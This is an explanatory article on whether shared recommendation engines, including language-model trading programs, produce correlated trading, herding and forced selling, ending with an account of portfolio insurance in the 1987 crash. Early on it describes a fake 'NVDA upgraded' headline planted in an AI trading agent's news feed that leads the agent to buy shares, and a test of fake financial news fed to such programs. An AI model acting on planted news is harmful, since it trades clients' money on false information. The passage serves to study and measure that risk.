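# Shared recommendation algorithms in finance and correlated trading across institutions

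## How a recommendation becomes a trade, and what counts as herding

In finance, a recommendation engine is any formula or model that turns data into advice to buy, sell or hold an asset, whether a person or a machine acts on it. Some are simple, such as the formulas research companies use to award stars to mutual funds. Others are the quantitative models hedge funds use to rank thousands of shares, or the hedging rules that set how much a pension fund sells as the market falls. Language models, the text-trained AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the newest kind. They can process news and company filings and give an opinion on a share.

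Many firms buy these engines from the same few suppliers or build them on the same data, which economists call a monoculture. Regulators fear that firms in a monoculture will make the same trades, so that a modest shock spreads from one to the next and impairs the market, a condition called systemic fragility. The worry is older than AI. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Union's financial stability watchdog, that people in finance already learn the same theory from the same textbooks.

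Whether the fear is justified depends on what happens between the data and the market price.

### From a headline to an order

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, follows one invented trade. On Day 1 an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters a trading program's news feed (NVDA is the ticker of the chip maker Nvidia). The program stores a note that the share's outlook is positive. On Day 3 it produces a case for buying, with a stated confidence of 90 per cent, and buys 2,000 shares. On Day 5 it buys 1,000 more. The position then loses money, and by Day 9 the trade is under review.

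At most asset managers, the model's output goes as a score or a note to a portfolio manager, who decides what a fund holds. She may reject it because she thinks the headline is wrong or because she already owns as much Nvidia as her rules allow. If she agrees with the advice, she chooses the size of the trade and sends an order to a trader, who may split it into small pieces to avoid moving the price.

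The other side of the order may be an ordinary seller or a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, say $99.95 and $100.05, and earns the difference. This works well while buyers and sellers arrive in similar numbers. When only buyers arrive, the market maker runs short of shares and raises both prices, which slows the buyers and draws in sellers. The change in price that an order itself causes is its price impact. An order for 2,000 Nvidia shares has almost no price impact, but orders from fifty large funds in the same hour may have a considerable one.

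Suppose the same headline reaches fifty firms. Five steps must happen before it leads to a disorderly market, and any of them can fail.

1. Shared inputs: the firms' engines use the same data, the same model or the same supplier. This fails where firms buy different feeds or train models on records of their own.
2. Similar advice: the engines return the same recommendation. They need not, even when the model is identical. Firms put different questions to it, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, as Cecchetti and colleagues note, because its output is partly a matter of chance.
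3. Similar positions: the firms act on the advice and end up holding, or selling, the same things. A manager who ignores the recommendation breaks this link, and so does a mandate, since a bond fund cannot buy Nvidia whatever its model recommends. Advice gets lost even without a person in the way. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which researchers fed fake financial news to a trading program: 69 per cent of the fake items reached the program's decision, but only 26.7 per cent changed the trade.
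4. Price pressure: the trades are large and one-sided enough to move the price. They will not be if plenty of other investors disagree and are happy to sell.
5. Forced selling: the price falls, and some holders must sell to meet a margin call, a risk limit or withdrawals, whatever they think the share is worth. Holders who have borrowed nothing and whose clients stay put can wait.

### Leverage and margin calls

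The fifth link is where a loss leads to further losses. Leverage means investing with borrowed money. For example, a fund might have $100 million from its investors, borrow $300 million and buy $400 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to make up at least a quarter of the shares' value, a cushion called margin.

The shares fall by 5 per cent. They are now worth $380 million, the debt is still $300 million, and the fund's own money is down to $80 million, a loss of 20 per cent. The fund's money is now only 21 per cent of the value of the shares, so the lender makes a margin call, a demand to restore the cushion. The fund can find $15 million of new cash, or it can sell $60 million of shares to repay debt. If it sells, a 5 per cent fall has forced it to sell nearly a sixth of its holdings at whatever price the market makers will give. The sale pushes the price down further,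 which cuts the value of the same shares in every other fund and may set off margin calls there. Cecchetti and colleagues class this as a risk of common exposure, in which one institution's hurried sales can damage another with which it has no contract.

A risk limit works in much the same way. A firm sets a limit on its own possible losses, and when markets become volatile it has to shrink its positions to stay under that limit.

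### Herding, correlated trading and crowding

Newspapers tend to call any rush of similar trades herding. The word has a narrower meaning in economics, and the difference matters for algorithms.

Herding is trading in the same direction as others because of what they do or are expected to do. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have bought on her own judgement but decides not to after learning that others have decided against it, or if she buys only because others are buying. For example, a manager is herding if she concludes from her own research that Nvidia is a sell but buys it because three rival funds just did.

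Correlated trading is trading in the same direction at the same time for any reason. Twenty managers who have never heard of one another may all buy Nvidia on Tuesday morning because they subscribe to the same engine, without any of them copying another. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". Their example is a sudden rise in interest rates, after which many investors cut their shareholdings because shares have become less attractive. They regard that response as efficient, whereas imitation may be wasteful. A shared engine fits this scheme poorly because its subscribers may all be responding to one model's mistake rather than to a fact such as a rate rise, yet their trades will look just as independent.

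Crowding occurs when so many investors hold the same positions that they cannot all sell without moving the price sharply. Ten funds might buy into a small company over two years, on different days and for different reasons, and together come to own 30 per cent of it. If 1 per cent of the company's shares trade on a normal day, selling all ten stakes at once would bring thirty days' normal trading volume to the market. Crowding can therefore build up without herding, and without any two funds trading on the same day.

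Every purchase of a share is also a sale, so the whole market cannot herd into buying. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that even a large part of the market is unlikely to do so, since a group that owns 80 per cent of a company's shares will probably include many buyers and many sellers. Researchers therefore have to look for herding in a smaller group whose members face similar decisions. If that group herds, investors outside it must take the other side of its trades.

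### Measuring agreement

The standard yardstick comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*. For one share in one quarter, count the funds that changed their holding and let p be the fraction of them that bought. Then

H = |p − E(p)| − E|p − E(p)|

Here E(p) is the fraction of funds expected to buy, which the three economists estimated from all the stocks their funds traded that quarter. The first term is the absolute difference between the actual fraction of buyers and E(p). The second is the average difference that would appear if each fund decided independently, with probability E(p) of buying. The formula includes it because independent decisions rarely match the expected fraction exactly, just as twenty tosses of a fair coin seldom give ten heads and ten tails.

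Suppose that 20 funds trade a share, 15 of them buy, and the norm is half. The first term is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. Twenty fair coin tosses differ from an even split by about 1.8 heads on average, or 0.09 as a fraction of 20. H is therefore about 0.16, which means roughly three more of the 20 funds bought than chance would explain. If 100 funds had traded and 75 had bought, chance would account for only 0.04 and H would be 0.21. An even split among the 20 gives −0.09, which is why researchers average H over many shares before interpreting it.

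Lakonishok and colleagues applied the formula to 769 American pension funds, run by 341 managers, from 1985 to 1989. They expected agreement, since the managers competed for the same clients and one company evaluated them all, but they found little. The mean H was 0.027. If half of managers would normally be buying, this means that 52.7 per cent were on one side of a typical trade and 47.3 per cent on the other. The median was 0.001. H reached 0.061 in the smallest fifth of companies but only 0.016 in the largest, where the managers did most of their trading. Because the data came from quarterly snapshots, they would not show funds selling together in one bad week and buying back before the quarter ended.

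H cannot show why the funds agreed. It is 0.16 whether the fifteen buyers copied one another, read the same earnings report, or paid for the same recommendation engine. The New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) faults earlier empirical work for calling clusters of trades herds when a public announcement could have produced the same clusters.

H also has a defect in the opposite direction. *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022), a Bank of England working paper, proves that H is too low on average, even as a simple measure of how many funds moved together. The formula subtracts the full gap that chance would produce, but chance sometimes offsets part of the group's movement. In the paper's simulations, H missed 20 to 100 per cent of the true figure. The size of the error also changes with the number of funds trading, so comparing H between a popular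 share and an obscure one is risky. A low H is therefore weaker evidence that funds are trading independently than it appears, and a high H still does not prove that they are imitating each other.

Price pressure is as hard to pin down. The shares that the pension managers bought on balance beat companies of similar size by 1.8 per cent in the same quarter, but Lakonishok and colleagues could not tell whether the buying had raised the prices or the rising prices had attracted the buyers. One common test is to watch what happens next. As *Institutional trading and near term stock returns* sets out the logic, a price that falls back after institutions have bought was probably under temporary pressure, while a price that keeps going suggests that the buyers knew something. (When similar trades steady a market and when they upset it is a question with a theory of its own.)

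H alone can't link agreement among funds to a particular engine. A researcher also has to know which funds used the engine, or find a time when it changed or stopped working while the news stayed the same.

### How many institutions let AI decide, and who supplies it

Surveys of AI in investing often do not clearly separate advice from orders, and the step between them matters most here. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* reports that, in a survey for the Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' group, 68 per cent of institutional investors reported moderate or extensive use of AI in "investment research and decision-making". That figure does not separate research from decisions.

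The consulting firm Mercer distinguished between using AI to inform decisions and letting it make them when it surveyed 131 asset managers around the world in February 2026. Mercer's *AI is boosting asset managers’ investment operations* (2026) reports that 55 per cent had built AI into at least one investment process and 27 per cent were trying it out. Seventy-three per cent used it for efficiency and 68 per cent for insight and analysis, but only 5 per cent let it decide, wholly or partly, on recommendations or trades. Mercer's *Moving Beyond the AI Pitch*, an article on the same survey, gives that last figure as 6 per cent. It also reports that managers used AI far more for research and idea generation than for building portfolios or executing trades.

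The survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found a similar pattern among about 100 firms. Eighty per cent used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, but only 2 per cent gave them much autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. It also reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

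AI's influence on portfolios extends beyond the 5 per cent. In Mercer's 2024 survey of managers, a fifth of the teams that used AI had it propose decisions that a person could override (InvestorDaily, *9 in 10 asset managers embrace or plan AI integration*). If the person rarely overrides them, the third link holds nearly as well as it would without human review.

The supply side is much more concentrated. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers 628 organisations, 352 of them financial firms. Of the financial firms, 76 per cent used models from OpenAI, 57 per cent from Google and 35 per cent from Anthropic. These percentages add up to well over 100, so many firms use more than one provider. Four of the five most common uses were back-office work, so the share of firms using OpenAI's models is a poor guide to how many take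 investment advice from them.

Three companies account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported in 2026, according to 凤凰网. In the 2024 survey, the top three accounted for 73 per cent of cloud providers, 44 per cent of model providers and 33 per cent of data providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a note by the law firm CMS. Outside suppliers provide more than half of the AI systems that British firms consider most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Among asset managers surveyed by Mercer, 63 per cent use off-the-shelf tools and only 28 per cent have developed their own models.

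All of this concerns the first link, and suppliers differ in how they could affect the others. A model provider might steer many firms into the same share. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, would not, though its failure could stop many firms from trading on the same afternoon. Suppliers of risk-management software could affect the last link, because firms that measure risk in the same way may reach their limits, and have to sell, on the same day. By Cecchetti and colleagues' count, the top four suppliers of this software hold more than half the market.

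## When similar trades steady prices and when they destabilise them

Suppose that Nvidia trades at $100 but its future cash flows justify a price of $110, which economists call its fundamental value. Forty funds buy the stock on the same morning because their recommendation engines identify it as underpriced, and the price reaches $110 by lunch instead of the following week. These correlated trades make the price more accurate, so anyone who sells that afternoon gets a fair price.

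Suppose instead that the forty engines misread the same headline and the share is really worth $100. The same orders produce the same rise, and anyone who buys at $110 loses money when the price falls back. A market maker could not tell the two cases apart from the orders alone. Theories of herding and crowding therefore address why investors who could think for themselves end up agreeing, and what happens when they all want to exit their positions.

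### Following the people ahead

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates herding with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. One hundred people arrive in turn, all initially believing that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each also has a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of the 100 favour B. The one person with a tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the initial 51 per cent and also chooses A. The third learns nothing from the second, who would have chosen A whatever her tip, and so faces the same choice. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

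If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that. Ignoring it was sensible for her but left the 98 people behind her worse off. Banerjee calls this harm the herd externality, and shows that before people knew their place in the queue, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people who decide one after another settle on the wrong choice. A cascade begins when a person does best to copy whoever went before, whatever her own information. For example, an investment might cost $50 and be equally likely to be worth $100 or nothing. Managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has a private opinion that is right 60 per cent of the time, and each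 sees what earlier managers did but not why.

The first manager follows her own opinion. If she invests, the second also invests when his opinion is good, and tosses a coin when it is bad because the evidence is balanced. If both have invested, the third invests even when her own opinion is bad, because two apparently good opinions outweigh it. From then on everyone copies, so their decisions reveal nothing about their own opinions. The chance that no such cascade has started after ten managers have decided is below 0.1 per cent.

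When each manager's own opinion has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the three economists' formula gives a 63 per cent chance that the cascade settles on the right answer and a 37 per cent chance that it settles on the wrong one. Copying is thus slightly better for each manager than relying on her own opinion. It is much worse for the group than a majority vote, since a hundred such managers, each voting on her own opinion, would reach the right answer about 97 per cent of the time.

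Cascades are also easy to break. Thousands of people may be following the crowd based on two or three private opinions, so one modest piece of public news can make them all change course. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), lists this fragility among the theory's main results.

A shared engine can waste information even when managers don't act one after another. If a hundred managers all subscribe to one engine and do no research, they have one opinion between them, whereas if each did their own research they would have a hundred, even if a cascade then hid most of them.

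A serious objection to applying these examples to the stock market is that share prices move, whereas the restaurants do not raise their prices as the queue grows and the investment above always costs $50. Once the first manager has bought, a market maker who knows how reliable her opinion is will charge $60. If the second manager's opinion is unfavourable, he values the investment at $50 and sells at $60. If it is favourable, he values the investment at $69 and buys. Either way, his trade reveals his opinion, so no cascade forms.

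Romano, in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, reviews the cases that escape this objection, including markets with trading costs, traders who care about their reputation, and news that is uncertain in more than one respect. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, reply that herds still occur with visible prices once investors can choose when to act instead of waiting for an assigned turn. These exceptions limit the objection, but a pure cascade is still a poor explanation for a rush into a heavily traded share like Nvidia. The theory may better explain how firms choose a recommendation engine than how they choose shares, because a firm can see which model provider its rivals use, and the provider does not raise its price each time another bank signs.

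### Copying to protect a reputation

Managers who invest other people's money have a further reason to copy each other. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager may rationally ignore good private information and mimic her peers because she worries how employers will judge her. In their model, nobody knows which managers are smart, and employers can judge only by the decision and the outcome. Smart managers tend to see the same evidence, so a manager who decides differently from her peers looks less likely to be smart. If she follows them and the investment fails, employers can attribute the failure to bad luck that affected capable managers too. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame".

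Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that copying can occur without this overlap in what smart managers see, which Scharfstein and Stein had thought necessary. Their result depended on a special assumption about the odds of success, which in the simplest version of the model means exactly 50 per cent. At almost any other odds, managers copy even when their signals are independent.

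In one example, half of all managers are smart and read an investment correctly 80 per cent of the time, while the others are right half the time, so a randomly chosen manager is right 65 per cent of the time. The investment has a 55 per cent chance of earning $100 million and otherwise loses $150 million. The first manager gets a good signal, which raises the chance of success to 69 per cent, and invests. The second gets a bad signal, which brings the chance back to 55 per cent. Investing would now lose her clients $12.5 million on average. But her reputation improves if her call turns out right, whatever the sums involved, and the investment is still more likely to succeed than fail, so she invests.

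Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this helps explain why stock analysts make similar forecasting errors, without assuming that they share a hidden source of bad luck. A widely used recommendation engine could offer the same cover. A manager who loses money on advice that her rivals also took can point to them, but if she overrode the engine, she has to explain the loss alone. This would strengthen the third link, from advice to positions, even at firms where a person must approve every trade.

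### Studying what others study

*Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1992) describes a form of herding that works through prices, so the objection to cascades does not apply to it. It arises among traders with short horizons. A trader who must close her position by Friday earns nothing from a fact that the market discovers in three years. She needs other traders to learn what she knows soon after she does and push the price her way. An investor who can hold a share forever would rather learn what nobody else knows, since the price will eventually reflect it.

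A short-term speculator will study whatever other speculators study. If many funds act on a popular engine's rating each Thursday, predicting the rating on Wednesday is profitable, even if the rating is worthless. Froot and colleagues show that there can be several such equilibria, and that speculators may even settle on information unrelated to fundamentals. In that case the price moves because traders expect it to, so their expectations are correct.

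### Not knowing how many others hold the trade

Crowding can happen without imitation. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, considered professional traders who each act on a sound model but cannot know, when they trade, how many others are using it.

For some trades, not knowing how many other funds are doing the same thing does little harm. A fund that buys shares because they are cheap relative to profits can tell when enough others have bought them, because the shares are no longer cheap. A fund that buys whatever has risen over the past year can't tell this from the price, because each new buyer pushes it up further and makes the signal look stronger. Suppose that $5 billion of buying would bring a group of shares to fundamental value, and that each fund invests $100 million, expecting about fifty funds to do the same. If only thirty invest, the shares stay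 too cheap, but if eighty do, their $8 billion pushes the price too high, even though every fund behaved reasonably.

Leverage adds a second problem in Stein's account. A fund deciding how much to borrow weighs its own risk of having to sell in a hurry, but ignores the losses its sales would cause other holders. A manager who takes advice from an outside recommendation engine is in much the same position as Stein's traders, since she may know that the supplier has many clients but not what they own.

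### Why a hundred funds can trade like three

Funds' orders cancel out more when they resemble one another less. Suppose 100 funds each have daily net orders with a standard deviation of $10 million, so that a typical fund buys or sells about that much on balance. If the orders are independent, they mostly cancel out. Their variances add, so the total has a standard deviation of √100 × $10 million, or $100 million.

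Now let every pair of funds have a correlation of 0.3, which is far from lockstep. With N funds, each with standard deviation σ, and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

σ² × [N + N(N − 1)ρ]

The second term counts the 9,900 pairs formed by matching each fund with every other. The bracket comes to 100 + 2,970 = 3,070, whose square root is 55.4. The standard deviation of the total is $554 million, more than five times the figure for independent funds.

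Adding more funds barely reduces the variability of the average order per fund. Its standard deviation is $5.54 million with 100 funds and $5.48 million with a million, because averaging cancels the differences between funds but not what their orders have in common. Relative to its size, the total order from the 100 correlated funds is as variable as the total from about 3.3 independent funds.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applied this calculation to a simulated market in which programs built on a few language models manage many clients' savings. The simulation based providers' market shares on current chatbot usage, where one company has about 80 per cent, and assumed that rival companies' models partly agree. However many clients the programs served, their views were equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors. Splitting the clients equally among a very large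 number of providers raised the figure only to 3.5.

A large total of similar trades is dangerous only if the market cannot absorb it. When the shared component is accurate information, as on the first Nvidia morning, $554 million of one-sided trading moves the price to where it should be.

### How selling feeds on itself

A short formula shows how far forced selling, the fifth link, can deepen a fall. Suppose that a price fall of x obliges some holders to sell, and that their sales push the price down by a further kx. That second fall triggers more sales and a third fall of k²x, and so on. The total is

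x + kx + k²x + … = x / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, a 2 per cent fall grows by 1 percentage point, then 0.5, then 0.25, and so on, until it totals 4 per cent. With k = 0.8, it totals 10 per cent. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and only something outside the loop, such as a trading halt or bargain hunters buying in, stops the fall.

The value of k depends on how much holders must sell for each point the price falls and how far each sale moves the price. Leverage determines how much they must sell. A fund that keeps its borrowing at the lender's limit, with shares worth L times its own money, must sell (L − 1) per cent of its holdings after a 1 per cent fall. The fund in the earlier margin call followed this rule, with an L of 4. How far each sale moves the price depends on market depth, the amount of trading a market can take without a large price change.

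The table assumes that funds at their borrowing limit own $50 billion of a group of shares and that a 2 per cent shock hits.

| Leverage (L) | Price fall per $1 billion sold | k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no borrowing) | 0.33% | 0 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.33 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 0.5 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.53% | 0.8 | 10% |

In the last two rows the funds are identical and the market is thinner. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, explain why depth tends to disappear when funds need it. Market makers and other traders who absorb sales also work with borrowed money. When they lose money, they can buy less, so each sale moves the price further. Lenders also raise their margin requirements when prices become more volatile. If the lender in the earlier example raised its requirement from 25 to 40 per cent, a fund with $100 million of its own could hold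 only $250 million of shares and would have to sell $150 million even if the price had not fallen. In a crisis, k can therefore rise while funds are selling.

Some forces dampen this feedback. Investors with cash and patience buy when a price falls below fundamental value, and large sales usually move prices less than proportionally. Kohli's simulation includes the second effect, and he found no level of adoption, up to 15 per cent of the market, at which selling became explosive. Even when he made price impact proportional and gave every account an automatic selling rule, k reached only about 0.06, which would turn a 2 per cent shock into 2.1 per cent. His simulated clients were ordinary savers who did not borrow, whereas k values like 0.8 arise with heavily leveraged holders in thin markets.

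Kohli's most surprising result is that giving more clients the same language model did not increase market-wide selling. Views about shares mostly move money between companies, for example from Microsoft to Nvidia, so a common view crowds individual shares but leaves the overall market roughly where it was. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules, shared by only some accounts, that cut a client's holdings when volatility rose or losses passed a threshold.

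A shared model did matter when the model was wrong. When Kohli fed a false burst of pessimism to the provider serving 80 per cent of clients, the market fell by as much as 1.05 per cent. With the same error at one of ten equal providers, it fell by 0.19 per cent.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI-managed accounts holding a tenth of the market. The accounts deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points. In the long decline of 2008, they made the final low 1.5 points shallower because they sold early and were buying again before the market hit bottom. These figures depend on the selling rules he assumed, but they show how the same rules can worsen a sudden crash and slightly soften a slow decline.

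### The reward for being different

The strongest reason to doubt that shared engines will crowd everyone into the same trades is that crowded trades stop being profitable. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that the return on costly information falls as more traders acquire it, because their trades put the information into the price. Suppose a subscription to an engine costs $1 million a year and its advice can extract $20 million a year in total from the rest of the market. Ten subscribers would make $2 million each before the fee. Twenty would only break even, and a twenty-first would do better to look for something the engine has missed. Adoption should therefore stop well before everyone subscribes.

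On one view, herding on good information is useful and short-lived, because prices reach fundamental value sooner, the profit disappears, and firms look for new data. The evidence on institutional herding partly supports this view. Studies of short horizons generally find that herding steadies prices, while studies of longer horizons often find that prices later reverse.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) used the Minority Game, a standard model of competition for a limited prize, to test whether language models respond to this incentive. In each round, eleven players simultaneously choose side A or side B. Those on the less popular side gain a point and the others lose one. All players see which side won the last three rounds. The players were copies of two Google models, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each run lasted 100 rounds,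 and the results use only the last 50.

A single copy of the stronger model scored 0.11 points a round better than the weaker ones, although it still lost points overall. With two or three copies, the advantage disappeared. With six copies, the stronger model did 0.33 points a round worse. When the stronger model filled all eleven seats, each player lost 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when the weaker model filled them.

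Chong and colleagues had worked out in advance where the advantage should vanish. Say that the weaker players lean towards one side with probability 0.5 + ε, and that the stronger model correctly picks the opposite side with probability q. The stronger players become too numerous for their own good when their share of the seats passes

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

The measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, give a predicted threshold of 14 per cent of the seats, with a range of 7 to 25 per cent because there was so little data. The threshold in the experiment was 13 per cent. Above the threshold, players who learned to split themselves between the two sides would keep a smaller advantage, while players who all followed the same reasoning would lose. With six copies, the predicted result was a gain of 0.36 if they split and a loss of 0.30 if they moved together. The actual result was close to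 the predicted loss.

The researchers then gave every player a private random number to help it choose differently from its copies. With six copies, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but the copies still lost. Only 58 per cent of the stronger model's choices matched those given by a simple rule based on the number, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Agreeing carried a real penalty, and the models failed to avoid it. The pilot was small, with one pair of models and only two runs at six copies. The prompt did not identify the models in the other seats, whereas a fund manager knows that her rivals can buy the same software. The game also penalises every majority, but in a market, funds that buy together on good news can all profit if they buy before the price has finished moving. The game therefore overstates the reward for being different.

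The incentive to differ also works slowly for trades like those Stein described, in which crowding raises the price and makes the trade look better until people try to exit. Managers protecting their reputations may never feel that incentive, because losing alongside everyone else does their reputations little harm.

### When the best choice for each firm makes them all alike

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, found conditions in which firms adopt the same algorithm and end up worse off, even without a crash or other shock. In their model, two firms hire from one pool of applicants. Each can rank applicants with its own staff or with an algorithm that is more accurate than the staff. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second hires the next applicant on the same list, and any mistake in the list affects both firms. If both use their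 own staff, the second firm ranks the remaining applicants independently and may notice somebody the first one undervalued. This can improve the quality of hires more than the algorithm's extra accuracy does. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and the average quality of their hires falls.

Grossman and Stiglitz would expect a trader in this position to leave the crowd. A share becomes more expensive when more traders want it, which makes agreement less profitable, whereas applicants in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model do not become more expensive when both firms want them. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result therefore applies best where prices adjust slowly or supply is limited, as with a new bond issue that two funds both want.

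Wagner (2011), in *Systemic Liquidation Risk and the Diversity–Diversification Trade-Off*, reached the related conclusion that diversification can make funds more likely to sell at the same time. Suppose there are two funds and two assets, and each asset has an independent 10 per cent chance of crashing in a given year. If each fund owns a different asset, both funds face a crash in the same year only 1 per cent of the time. If each owns half of both, they hold identical portfolios. If a crash in either asset is then enough to breach the funds' risk limits, both must sell in the same year 19 per cent of the time, and neither can count on the other as a buyer.

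Diversification still protects each fund against ordinary losses, so the right amount depends on how much it costs to sell when others are selling. Wagner showed that investors who account for that cost will choose different portfolios, giving up some diversification to avoid selling alongside everyone else. A recommendation algorithm that gives every client the same diversified portfolio removes those differences, even if its advice is sound for each client individually. A manager who departs from that portfolio by holding unusual assets takes extra risk every year but benefits only when everyone else has to sell, and her clients may compare her with her rivals and leave before then.

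## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. Its largest one-day fall in the crash of 1929 had been 12.8 per cent. President Reagan appointed a panel to investigate, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission after its chairman, concluded that portfolio insurance had played a leading role.

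Portfolio insurance was an early recommendation engine. A few advisers supplied many pension funds with the same kind of formula, which used the latest market price to calculate how many shares to hold, and therefore how many to sell when prices fell.

### The formula

According to the lecture notes *Investments*, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, developed portfolio insurance and sold it through their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein. They started from the put option, a contract that lets its owner sell a share at a fixed price, which limits the loss if the share falls. Option theory shows that an investor can get similar protection without buying a put, by moving money between shares and cash according to a rule. Banks took up the idea, and in *This Is the End*, Bookstaber (2017) recalls running such programmes at Morgan Stanley for clients including Chrysler,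 Ford and Gillette.

A simplified version, which Kalife and Mouti (2017) describe in products of recent years, keeps the holding of shares at a constant multiple of the fund's cushion, meaning its wealth above a chosen floor:

shares = 4 × (wealth − floor)

A fund with $100 million and a floor of $80 million has a cushion of $20 million, so it holds four times that, $80 million, in shares and the other $20 million in cash. When shares fall by 10 per cent, its shares are worth $72 million and its wealth is $92 million. The cushion is now $12 million and the target for shares is $48 million, so the fund must sell $24 million of shares, a third of its remaining holding. The table continues the example through two more falls of the same size.

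| Fall in share prices | Shares before selling ($m) | Wealth ($m) | Target ($m) | Must sell ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 72.0 | 92.0 | 48.0 | 24.0 |
| Second 10% | 43.2 | 87.2 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| Third 10% | 25.9 | 84.3 | 17.3 | 8.6 |

After the three falls, which add up to 27 per cent, the insured fund has $84.3 million, while a fund that kept all its original shares would have $78.3 million. But if the market dropped by 10 per cent and then jumped straight back, the insured fund would have only $97.3 million, because it owned fewer shares during the recovery.

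An insured fund sells exactly as fast as the leveraged fund in the earlier margin call, even though it has borrowed nothing, because the floor has the same effect as the debt. A pension fund can normally wait out a fall in prices without selling, but one that adopted the formula gave up that option.

Somebody also has to buy what the insured fund sells. Perold and Sharpe's *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation* compares portfolio insurance with other rules, including one that keeps a constant mix of shares and cash. A $100 million fund that always holds 80 per cent in shares would buy only $1.6 million of shares after the same 10 per cent fall. It would take fifteen such funds to buy what one insured fund sells.

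According to Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, the strategy works only if transaction costs are low and prices move continuously, without jumps. If the market fell 29 per cent before the fund in the example could sell anything, its wealth would be $76.8 million, below the floor. A single client could reasonably assume that its own orders would not cause such a gap, but this was a poor assumption once many clients relied on it. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases like this, in which using a model undermines its assumptions.

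By October 1987 institutions had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Many managers had also bought more shares than they otherwise would have, because they expected to get out in time by following the formula. Clients had different floors, which changed how much each should sell, but every version of the formula required selling when the market fell. The first two links, shared inputs and similar advice, are therefore not in doubt.

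### The three days before the crash

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and interest rates rose. The same morning, members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which lowered the share prices of likely targets. The Dow lost 95 points that day, 57 on Thursday and 108 on Friday, about a tenth of its value in total.

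Most insurers sold stock index futures rather than shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade. These contracts were traded in Chicago, and their value follows an index such as the S&P 500. Insurers sold the equivalent of $530 million of shares on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. The selling spread to New York through index arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares, which brought the two prices back together.

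The task force calculated that a typical portfolio insurance model called for selling more than 20 per cent of a portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. Insurers following such models should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday night, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend one adviser told a client, which had followed the adviser's instructions exactly until then, to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

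Hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension and endowment funds understood the formulas and could see the insurers' backlog of sales, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. The insurers' sales were correlated trading, since each client was following its own formula, whereas the institutions that sold ahead of them were herding.

### Monday and Tuesday

On Monday portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, more than 40 per cent of the volume excluding market makers' own trades. Three insurers accounted for $2.8 billion of that. In New York, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares. A single institution sold thirteen batches of almost $100 million each between about 10.30 am and 2 pm. When it stopped and index arbitrage slowed, the Dow briefly recovered to 2,000.

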